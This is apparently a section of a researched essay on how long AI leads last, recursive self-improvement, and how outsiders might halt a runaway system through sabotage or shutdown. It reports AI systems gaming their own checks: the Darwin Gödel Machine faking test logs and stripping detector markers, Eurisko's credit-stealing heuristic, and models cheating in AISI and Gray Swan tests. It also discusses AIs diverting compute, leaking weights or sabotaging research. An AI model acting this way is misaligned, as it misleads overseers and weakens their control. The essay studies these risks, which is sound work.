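Gaps between the leading laboratories are small and often change direction. Measured against the frontier trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index since April 2024, OpenAI has ranged from a month and a half ahead to almost six months behind, and Google DeepMind from slightly ahead to about seven months behind. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from October 2026, reports that no model led on all nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first on three of them, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best in tests of scientific work.

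The gap between the United States and China has been larger and more consistent. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier after testing it in April 2026.

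Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, so the gap between China and the United States overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points in score in the first months of 2026. But Epoch AI also measures the frontier's pace at 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

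Part of the discrepancy may come from how analysts turn scores into months. Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's score rarely matches an earlier frontier model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can match the follower to the frontier model scoring just above it, match it to the one scoring just below, or fit smooth lines to both groups and measure the distance between the lines. The first two methods err in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the third. A difference of three months would matter a lot to an outsider deciding whether it had time to negotiate.

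Other comparisons suggest that China has almost caught up. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 3% in October, down from 9% in May. The October figure is based on the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

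These percentages are weak evidence about how long a lead would last, because public benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are. In the same month, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leader. The strongest open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, or 26 without Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer, Moonshot AI, had not yet released its weights. According to IT之家, 60% of the new index's weight comes from private questions or hidden answers, which laboratories cannot easily train on. The new index also gives much more weight to practical work by agents.

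Cyber capability matters in particular because a system that is good at it may be able to steal weights or hide on other people's machines. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models four months older on short, specific tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released just under seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3.

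A model can be near the top overall and still be well behind in one dangerous skill. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had typically stopped at step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which a defender who looked only at the averages could miss.

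Suppose again that the leader doubles every six months and a follower starts doubling every month. The average seven-month gap between the United States and China would last about six weeks, and the four-month gap between closed and open models would last 24 days. Even the largest American lead that Epoch has recorded, 14 months, would last less than three months. These figures come from released models, so an outsider with a much better unreleased model would have longer. A challenger may also have a stronger system that nobody outside has tested.

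### How leads shrink

A follower can catch up by growing faster or by taking what the leader has already built. Davidson regards the second route as the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the others only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

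In AI, even a small hint may be enough to help rivals catch up. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its performance improved as it used more computing power to answer. A leader that keeps its weights secret can still reveal that an approach works, which saves its rivals from using computing power on approaches that don't.

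In distillation, the follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to a product that the leader sells, not stolen files. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

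Distillation may leave gaps in the copied model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. A follower can distill only the answers it receives, and the leading developers' safeguards restrict dangerous requests. If this explanation is right, a follower that relied on distillation would still have to develop on its own some of the skills most useful for resisting an outsider.

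A leader can also regain some of its lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow from 3–6 months to as much as 9 months. One reason is that American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and have improved their defences against distillation. The other is that the US government has restricted renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. The Korea Times notes that Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth within two months of its release because American companies had released newer models.

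If the challenger steals the outsider's weights, the outsider loses its lead in a single step, and *L* in the growth law falls to 1. Before the theft, with *p* = 2 and an eightfold lead, the challenger needed eight times the outsider's constant *k* to overtake it. Afterward it needs only a slightly higher *k* than the outsider's, which it might get from having more chips.

A follower that steals the leader's model catches up, but it may not improve as fast afterwards, because it still needs computing power to run the model. IAPS notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models because it has less compute. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's upcoming accelerator at 2 petaflops for low-precision calculations and Nvidia's Rubin at 50. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory with the stolen model and as many chips as the leader, but a twenty-fifth of the computing power, would improve its software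 a fifth as fast.

Leaks might also become rarer once AI does the research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter argued that there would eventually be no human spies and no humans who knew anything worth stealing. The commenter expected that preventing AI researchers from leaking would be fairly easy, and that a less advanced rival would find it much harder to hack a more advanced project. On this view, a head start of years would certainly be enough to outgrow the world, and one of months might be.

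This assumes that the AI researchers are loyal. A rogue AI might leak its own weights. Secrecy inside the challenger would also hurt the outsider, because people are one of the main sources of early warning. Harrow learned about Pell's system from an engineer, and a project run almost entirely by AI may have no engineer who could talk.

A leader can also use up its lead by choosing to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, because if they slowed more, those states would pull ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because people keep finding new reasons to believe that China is about to catch up.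 The lead needed also depends on how fast the rival improves. A nine-month lead might be ample against a rival that keeps its current pace, yet last less than two months against one that starts doubling every month, so no fixed number of months is safe unless the leader can also tell when its rival speeds up.

### Growing back after a cut

An outsider that acts in time still has to consider how quickly the challenger could recover. Suppose the outsider cuts the challenger's capability to 1% of its current level while that capability is doubling every month. Under exponential growth, recovery takes 6.6 months. At *p* = 1.2 it takes 11.7 months, and at *p* = 2 it takes 198 months, or 16.5 years.

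A high exponent makes a lead less valuable but makes cutting the system's capability far more valuable. A system with *p* = 2 grows quickly because it is already capable. If it is cut to 1% of its former level, its first doubling takes 100 months instead of one, and it stays weak for most of its recovery. Under exponential growth, the doubling time is the same at every level, so an outsider would have to repeat the cut every 6.6 months to keep the system from passing its old level.

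These long recovery times apply only if the cut removes what was driving the growth. In the growth law, *A* includes everything the system has learned about improving itself. An outsider that shuts down a data centre removes none of that knowledge, so in Jones's model the shutdown reduces the compute term, C^λ, but not *A*.

If the outsider cuts compute to 1%, the supply of AI labour, CA, immediately falls by 99%, and software progress falls to 0.01^λ of its earlier rate. If λ is 1, this is a hundredfold slowdown. If λ is 0.5, it is tenfold, so a doubling that took one month takes ten. Taking Anthropic's staff surveys literally would give a λ of 0.28, and progress would then slow less than fourfold. A lower λ means the AI researchers were getting in one another's way more, so the challenger loses less when most of them disappear.

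The loss of labour still matters in the meantime, because a challenger left with 1% of its compute can run far fewer copies to attack networks, persuade people or earn money, and it may be unable to train another large model. To restore its former workforce without regaining any compute, it would have to make its software 100 times as efficient. With λ at 0.5 and otherwise exponential growth, this would take about 66 months.

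But the challenger might rent or steal replacement chips. Suppose this takes three months. Its software becomes about 23% more efficient in that time, so it restarts with slightly more AI labour than it had before the cut. The outsider gains 2.7 months, almost all of it from the time the challenger spends looking for hardware. A government that shuts one data centre but leaves others open to the challenger may therefore achieve very little.

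If Pell's weights are deleted but its chips and staff remain, the staff can download an open model and start again. The best open models have recently been only about four months behind the frontier, while Pell was a year behind Harrow when Pell's system began to speed up. If Harrow is at the frontier, an open model might be more capable than the one Pell lost. Pell would then only have to redo the changes its own system had made.

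## What changes if it grows by exploiting flaws in its own upgrade process?

Harrow's estimate of how long its lead will last assumes that each of Pell's rounds makes the system more capable. Pell's managers believe this because the system's test scores keep rising. But a system that designs its own experiments could raise its scores either by getting better at research or by exploiting a weakness in how Pell tests new versions. It could also exploit a weakness that gives it something more useful than a score, such as extra computing power or a way around a safety review.

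The upgrade process is everything that produces, tests and approves the next version of a system. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. This matters more in a self-improving system than in an ordinary product, because the score may determine which version designs the next one.

### The steps of an upgrade

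The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, is a small example of a complete upgrade process. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the language model fixed and let the agent change only the software around it, such as its tools and workflow. In each round, a selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and is tested on 50 more tasks, and the strongest candidates go on to 200 in total.

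After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the original. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

An AI company's upgrade process is far bigger, but people or AI systems still have to propose a change, test it, score it, approve the new version and give it resources. What a challenger could gain depends on which step has the flaw.

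| Step | Possible flaw | What the challenger could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | The system can alter the records that guide the next proposal | Influence over its own development |
| Test it | The system can reach the answers, or the machines that run the test | A pass without the skill, and perhaps access to those machines |
| Score it | The system can change what the scoring program reads | A higher score |
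| Approve it | AI reviewers fail to report problems | Release of a version that people would have rejected |
| Give it resources | Nobody checks what the system does with its computing power | More copies, or training runs that nobody authorised |

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop with 20 participants, covers many of these possibilities. It warns that AI agents could plant unwanted goals in the synthetic data that trains a successor, falsify the results of safety experiments, or keep quiet about harmful behaviour when developers use them to review other models. Agents could also divert computing power from approved experiments to their own research.

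These scenarios were hypothetical, but AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has since run into a flaw of this kind in its own testing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. AISI had misconfigured the task, so the model could not have solved it honestly. The institute thinks the attempt might have worked against weaker security. The model was probably only looking for an answer, but success would have given it access to the machines used to evaluate it.

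### Real gains and better scores

An exploit that brings real gains changes the race between the challenger and the outsider. In the growth law, extra chips raise the constant *k*, and skipping a check shortens the generation time. Suppose one week of Pell's two-week round is a safety review. A system that found a way around the review would finish a round every week, doubling its pace without getting any better at research.

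Skipping a capability test would be much worse for the challenger than skipping a safety review. A safety review does nothing to make the next version more capable, but the process uses capability tests to select which changes to keep. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues made their agent always build on its latest version, however badly that version performed, as long as it could still edit code. Bad changes then made later improvements harder to achieve.

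An exploit that only raises a system's score can leave the system weaker than before. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a startup that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced a separate system for writing faster code to train AI models. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up* reports that the company had claimed speed-ups of up to 100 times, but one user found that the system's code ran three times slower. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* quotes Sakana admitting that the system had exploited loopholes in its benchmark.

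A self-improving laboratory that trusted such a benchmark would have adopted the slower code and recorded a huge gain. An outsider reading its announcements might have concluded that an intelligence explosion was starting. Users caught Sakana's mistake quickly because they could test the claim themselves, but nobody outside a laboratory can test its internal tools.

A false score can also lead to real power if the upgrade process gives high scorers more control or resources. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, surveyed in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), puts its best-scoring version in charge of the next improvement, so a version that had inflated its score would get that role without being more capable. Likewise, a company that gives its highest-scoring model the most chips might be giving them to a model that is only good at cheating.

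### Eurisko

The problem is more than 40 years old. In *EURISKO* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and chip design. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones and alter its own code. Each heuristic had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which helped determine which rules the program prioritized.

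One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, called H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest rating possible. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. In fact, H59 had discovered nothing. Whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code in a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify.

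Eurisko also exploited other people's rules, and this brought it real victories. In the wargame Traveller, players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between designs and found loopholes that the game's designers had missed. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Its fleet of 96 ships won the national tournament in 1981.

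The organisers then changed the rules to remove most of the fleet's unusual advantages. Eurisko designed a very different fleet and won again in 1982. Many of its old designs had become illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics it had learned about the game still worked, including a preference for nearly extreme choices.

Lenat thought little of this would apply to real naval design. He also gave himself 60% of the credit for the win, because he checked the results about every 12 hours of running time and removed heuristics he thought were bad. So Eurisko is better evidence of what a self-modifying program can find when a person regularly removes its mistakes than of what such a program would do alone.

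### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its tests

Lenat's problem came back when language models began to modify their own software. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests, when it had run none. The agent later read the log in its context and mistakenly treated the changes as tested.

The researchers then asked the agent to fix this habit. They scored its attempts with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's tool-use logs. Many of its solutions worked. But in some cases the agent removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and the detector falsely reported success, once with a perfect score.

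The researchers caught the cheating easily because the archive records every change and its ancestry. Checking these records works well for 80 versions produced over two weeks, but it would be much harder for thousands of versions a day. Another AI could read the records, but then someone would have to check that AI.

Most of the machine's improvement seems to have been real. Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside both the original agent and the best version from the SWE-bench run. The original solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved version 59.5%. The improved version also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, although the process never used that benchmark to select it. The best version from the Polyglot run transferred much less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

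An outsider could give a challenger tests that played no part in its development. If most of the apparent gain disappeared, the challenger would probably be weaker than its record suggested. However, this requires access to the system, and a challenger that recognised the test might deliberately do badly.

### Why not demand a proof?

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that doesn't use tests. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial, so a lucky score or a faked log could not get a change approved. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the code it can rewrite includes the part that searches for proofs.

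However, the proof requirement protects only the step from proposal to approval. The proof shows that a change is better according to the machine's utility function, the formal statement of what the machine is supposed to achieve. If the designers write the wrong function, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

An AI may also be unable to prove that a successor's reasoning can be trusted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reviews work on this "Löbian obstacle", named after a theorem in logic. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that requires such a proof before approving a successor may therefore be unable to approve one that reasons as powerfully as it does, and may end up accepting only weaker ones.

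In practice, nobody can produce proofs of this kind anyway. An extra tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the model and the task, and the code alone doesn't show which. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. It also finds that builders of practical systems have given up the Gödel machine's guarantees and rely on statistical evidence such as benchmark scores.

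Benchmarks can mislead even when nobody cheats. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better score on validation data does not justify a change unless the range of versions the agent could reach stays limited relative to the amount of data. Otherwise the process will eventually find a version that scores well by luck. Suppose 80 versions can each solve 20% of a large set of tasks. On a sample of 60 of those tasks, the luckiest version would probably solve about a third. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise to 50% is too large to be this kind of luck, but a laboratory that compared thousands of small changes could easily mistake luck for progress.

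Later designs let the system change more of its own upgrade process. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the system edit its procedure for self-modification. Its main experiments keep the rule for choosing parents fixed, although the researchers also tried letting the system improve that rule. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. To prevent drift, the process promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator.

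Those fixed answers serve much the same purpose as Lenat's protected layer. They are a sensible safeguard for programming tasks, where somebody can supply correct answers. They would be harder to use for the most important judgements in AI research, such as which idea deserves a month of computing power, because the answer may not be known until the month is over.

### How often current models cheat

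A system can cheat even if the measure is well designed and the system is not malicious. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem*, theoretical work from 2022 found that a sufficiently capable system can generally exploit a measure that only approximates what its designers want. The 2026 tests suggest that models differ widely in how often they try.

All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated in some runs without being prompted to. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Decoder reports that AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and that it attributed much of the difference to how developers had trained the models. When AISI asked about this behaviour, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

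In December, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, but 11% on the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark. That was still the lowest rate in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, which lists Grok at 78%.

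These tests measure what finished models do when given a task, so they are indirect evidence about an upgrade process. But training is part of that process. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan explaining that a model rewarded in training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the real work. Google reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training.

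Even a low rate of cheating makes at least one case likely over many rounds. If a system cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities and each round offers one, the chance that it cheats at least once in a hundred rounds is about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%. Most of these cases might do no lasting harm, but the ones that change which version survives could affect every later round.

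### How this could mislead an outsider

Anyone who forecasts from past progress assumes that the same process will keep producing the same kind of gain. Suppose a challenger's measured capability rises 20% each round, but its real capability rises only 10%. After ten rounds, it appears 6.2 times as capable as when it started but is only 2.6 times as capable. An outsider that trusts the scores may intervene too early and find it harder to persuade anyone the next time.

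The opposite mistake, underestimating the challenger, is more dangerous. Benchmarks measure how well a system performs tasks, not how many chips it controls or how many reviewers it has learned to get past. A challenger could gain much more power through one flaw while its scores hardly changed, and the outsider would see nothing unusual until the extra resources began to speed up the challenger's research.

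Fixing the flaw only prevents further gains. Eurisko won its second tournament with knowledge it had gained partly by exploiting rules that had since changed. If Pell's system had used a faulty permission to rent extra servers, correcting the permission would not take away the servers or erase what the system had learned on them. The outsider would need a full list of what the system had gained, and the system's own logs might be the only record.

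Faults can also pass from one version to the next. Clymer and colleagues warn that automated development could compromise later systems in ways that are hard to notice and difficult to reverse. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines how tampered benchmarks could leave a lasting fault in a self-modifying agent. Fully removing a fault might require going back to the last version without it. If that version was ten of Pell's two-week rounds ago, the company would lose 20 weeks of progress, and managers in a race would have a strong reason to persuade themselves that a smaller repair was enough.

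The outsider's upgrade process may have the same flaw, especially if both companies use the same public benchmarks or coding tools. Suppose Harrow appears to be eight times as capable as Pell, but Harrow's scores exaggerate its ability by a factor of two and Pell's are accurate. The real lead is fourfold, so if Pell's capability doubles every month, Harrow has a month less than it thought before Pell catches up. Harrow could make things worse by speeding up its own AI in response, because it would then rely more heavily on tests it hadn't checked.

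### How flaws could help an outsider

A system that depends on a flawed process may damage itself. Eurisko never improved its own control code, and every attempt produced bugs. In another experiment, it created a heuristic that recommended removing all machine-written heuristics. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first Eurisko removed.

Language models have similar difficulties when they judge their own work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that most self-improvement loops soon stop making progress. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning, and revising an answer can make it worse. Training successive models on their predecessors' output can also cause model collapse, a gradual loss of the variety in the original data. A challenger that fooled its own tests might therefore stall without anyone intervening.

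I doubt an outsider should count on the system damaging itself. The damage helps only if it comes before the system gains something dangerous, and an upgrade process that produces many versions can discard the broken ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving even though some ancestors of its best version had scored worse than their parents.

An outsider could make more use of the challenger's dependence on honest feedback. If a self-improving system needs reliable tests from outside, whoever supplies them can withhold them or find out early that the scores are false. An independent evaluator with private tasks could do for a laboratory what Lenat's protected layer did for Eurisko, as long as the system could not reach the evaluator's machines. This would work much better with a company that wants the truth about its model than with a rogue AI that could write its own tests.

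Feeding the challenger false results would be riskier. It might slow the challenger down, but it might also produce a system with strange faults that was still powerful enough to do harm. If the two companies shared data or benchmarks, the false results could also end up in the outsider's own models.

### Would an AI want a better successor?

The usual view is that an advanced AI would look for ways to improve itself, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* concludes that such a system would by default try to defeat simple blocks on its growth. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because they would have the same reasons as people to fear a more capable AI. He claims only that capable,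 goal-directed systems would act as if they had fears, not that they really have them.

His example is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. If it builds a better AI with a different goal, the two will compete for resources. They will also compete if the successor has a copy of the same goal but gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. Even if the successor is trained on a shared objective, it may learn to value something that merely correlated with that objective in training.

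Researchers have seen this last problem in practice. They rewarded an AI for using keys to open chests in an environment where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to value keys for their own sake. Similarly, an AI that had learned to value bending metal into clips might produce a successor that valued casting them, which would be a failure by the first AI's standards.

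Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor, which means making sure the successor keeps the AI's goals. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can understand the argument but few can do advanced AI research, and alignment is hardest, because nobody has solved it. He therefore predicts that, at least if the AIs had any say, progress would level off at roughly human ability until they could safely align their successors. He adds that a few such AIs might cooperate by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human research to keep people from building more capable AIs.

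Critics reply that a simple goal may be easy to pass on. An AI that cared only about paper clips could check its successor more easily than an AI with complicated, humanlike values, so caution would slow the safer system more. This reply is strongest for an AI with an explicitly programmed goal. Today's models acquire their goals in training, and those goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret. Even a simple goal stored that way might be hard to copy into a different model.

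Other upgrades only add speed, and a system that runs faster on better hardware may keep its goals. Salib accepts that this is less risky for the AI, but points out that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. He also thinks a much faster mind might develop different priorities. The need for a factory is a weak obstacle, because more efficient software can also make a system faster or let it run more copies on the chips it has. Salib says copies might compete with the original if each valued only its own output, but the original could limit this risk by making temporary copies that cannot copy themselves.

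I find the selection argument the most convincing reply. In the discussion that KvmanThinking began with *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (2025), the commenter faul_sname imagined 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a successor because it might not share their goals. The remaining agent builds it, either because it doesn't care or because it wrongly believes that the goals will carry over. The commenter added that an ordinary coding agent asked to speed up a piece of code will normally do so, and is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help to train a competitor.

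AI companies already use their models for a large share of the work on the next ones, and the models generally do what their developers ask. Salib's prediction could still be right, because it concerns systems that can refuse and understand why they might want to. But a company whose model refused could retrain it or use a different one. An upgrade process that promotes the highest scorer would tend to weed out refusal too, even if nobody intended it, because later versions would come only from those that agreed to build them.

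## Could a rival or a government halt it while it still depends on known data centres?

Suppose Pell's system runs in three data centres, the government knows where they are, and no copy exists anywhere else. This is about the best position an outsider could hope for, because everything the system does needs electricity at one of the three sites. The outsider has to reach the machines in time and keep them from restarting, but it doesn't have to understand or outwit the system.

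### What each intervention removes

States have used or considered most of the available means before, usually against other countries' nuclear programmes. These means differ mostly in what they leave intact. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND's Karl Mueller lists targets an attacker could choose, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them.

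| Intervention | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Every running copy and any training under way | Chips, stored weights, staff and methods |
| Seizing the site | Chips, and the weights and records stored there | Staff and methods |
| Cyber sabotage | A training run, some hardware, or trust in the model | Most of the chips, and usually an earlier saved version |
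| Physical attack | Buildings and chips, until someone replaces them | Methods and surviving staff |

Cutting the power is the fastest method, but also the easiest to undo. Developers save their models regularly during training, so the system can resume from the last saved version once the power returns. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security would give an outsider similar control from a distance. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), chips would stop working without a valid operating licence. Chips already installed without this licence check would presumably keep working.

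Seizing a data centre gives the outsider the system's records as well as its hardware. The outsider could use the records to find out what the system had gained and whether any copies had left the site. But a government can seize only what its police or soldiers can reach, and in another country that would mean an invasion. Whoever seizes the weights also acquires a powerful AI, and others might reasonably ask what the new holder intends to do with it.

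Cyber sabotage is quieter but less reliable. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier version. Hardware is also hard to destroy this way. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to different operators, who can switch them off once an attack begins.

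Sabotage might do more lasting harm by making developers doubt their own model. Oscar Delaney of IAPS suggests that China could plant hidden faults in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust the model for sensitive work. This would worry a government that needed a reliable military system, but it would do much less to stop a rogue AI that was willing to risk hidden faults.

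Physical attack destroys the most hardware, which could take a long time to replace because the supply of advanced chips is fragile. It also harms people outside the dispute. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than half of US government agencies are adopting AI agents, and that agents also manage complex work in banking, health care and emergency response. If Pell rents out part of its data centres, destroying them may also shut down a hospital's software.

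None of these measures removes what people have learned about making the system improve itself, so the outsider also needs to control the supply of replacement chips or persuade the people in charge not to try again.

### MAIM's answer

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking dominance through AI. It argues that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system itself may threaten everyone if it doesn't. The state will therefore act before it finds out which will happen, and it can do so because large AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. A government that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail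 and should not make one.

In the proposal's escalation ladder, as Abecassis summarises it, states would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder measure is enough before trying a more dangerous one.

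Several further measures aim to keep the arrangement stable. States would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, and learn to tell them apart from data centres that only run consumer services. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections, eventually with the help of AI. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage, because MAIM works only while everyone's projects remain vulnerable.

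The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine behind nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective:

- An attack crosses a clear line.
- The victim can see it coming.
- The victim knows who launched it.
- The victim's own weapons survive it.
- Retaliation almost certainly succeeds.
- The weapons do not launch themselves.
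- Everyone understands all of this.

They argue that AI development lacks these features or has them only doubtfully.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this criticism holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that a state that sabotages a project in advance does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and that the fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody knows who would carry it out.

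The reply makes it more important that a state planning to act first can see the danger coming, recognise when it is serious enough, and be fairly confident of success. Attribution matters too, at least on the lower steps of the ladder, because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If Pell's managers blame a failed training run on a software bug, they will not know they have been warned.

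### Could an outsider see the danger in time?

Outsiders can most easily see chips, power supplies and buildings, but Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist writing for AI Frontiers, doubts that these are good measures of progress towards superintelligence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold would also track new algorithms, architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, none of which is visible in satellite images.

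Recursive self-improvement is harder to detect from outside than ordinary progress. In the growth law with fixed compute, a system can improve faster than exponentially without new chips. The data centre would look the same from outside in the last month of this improvement as in the first, and might draw about the same power. A large new data centre is evidence that someone could start an intelligence explosion, but it is little help in judging whether one is under way.

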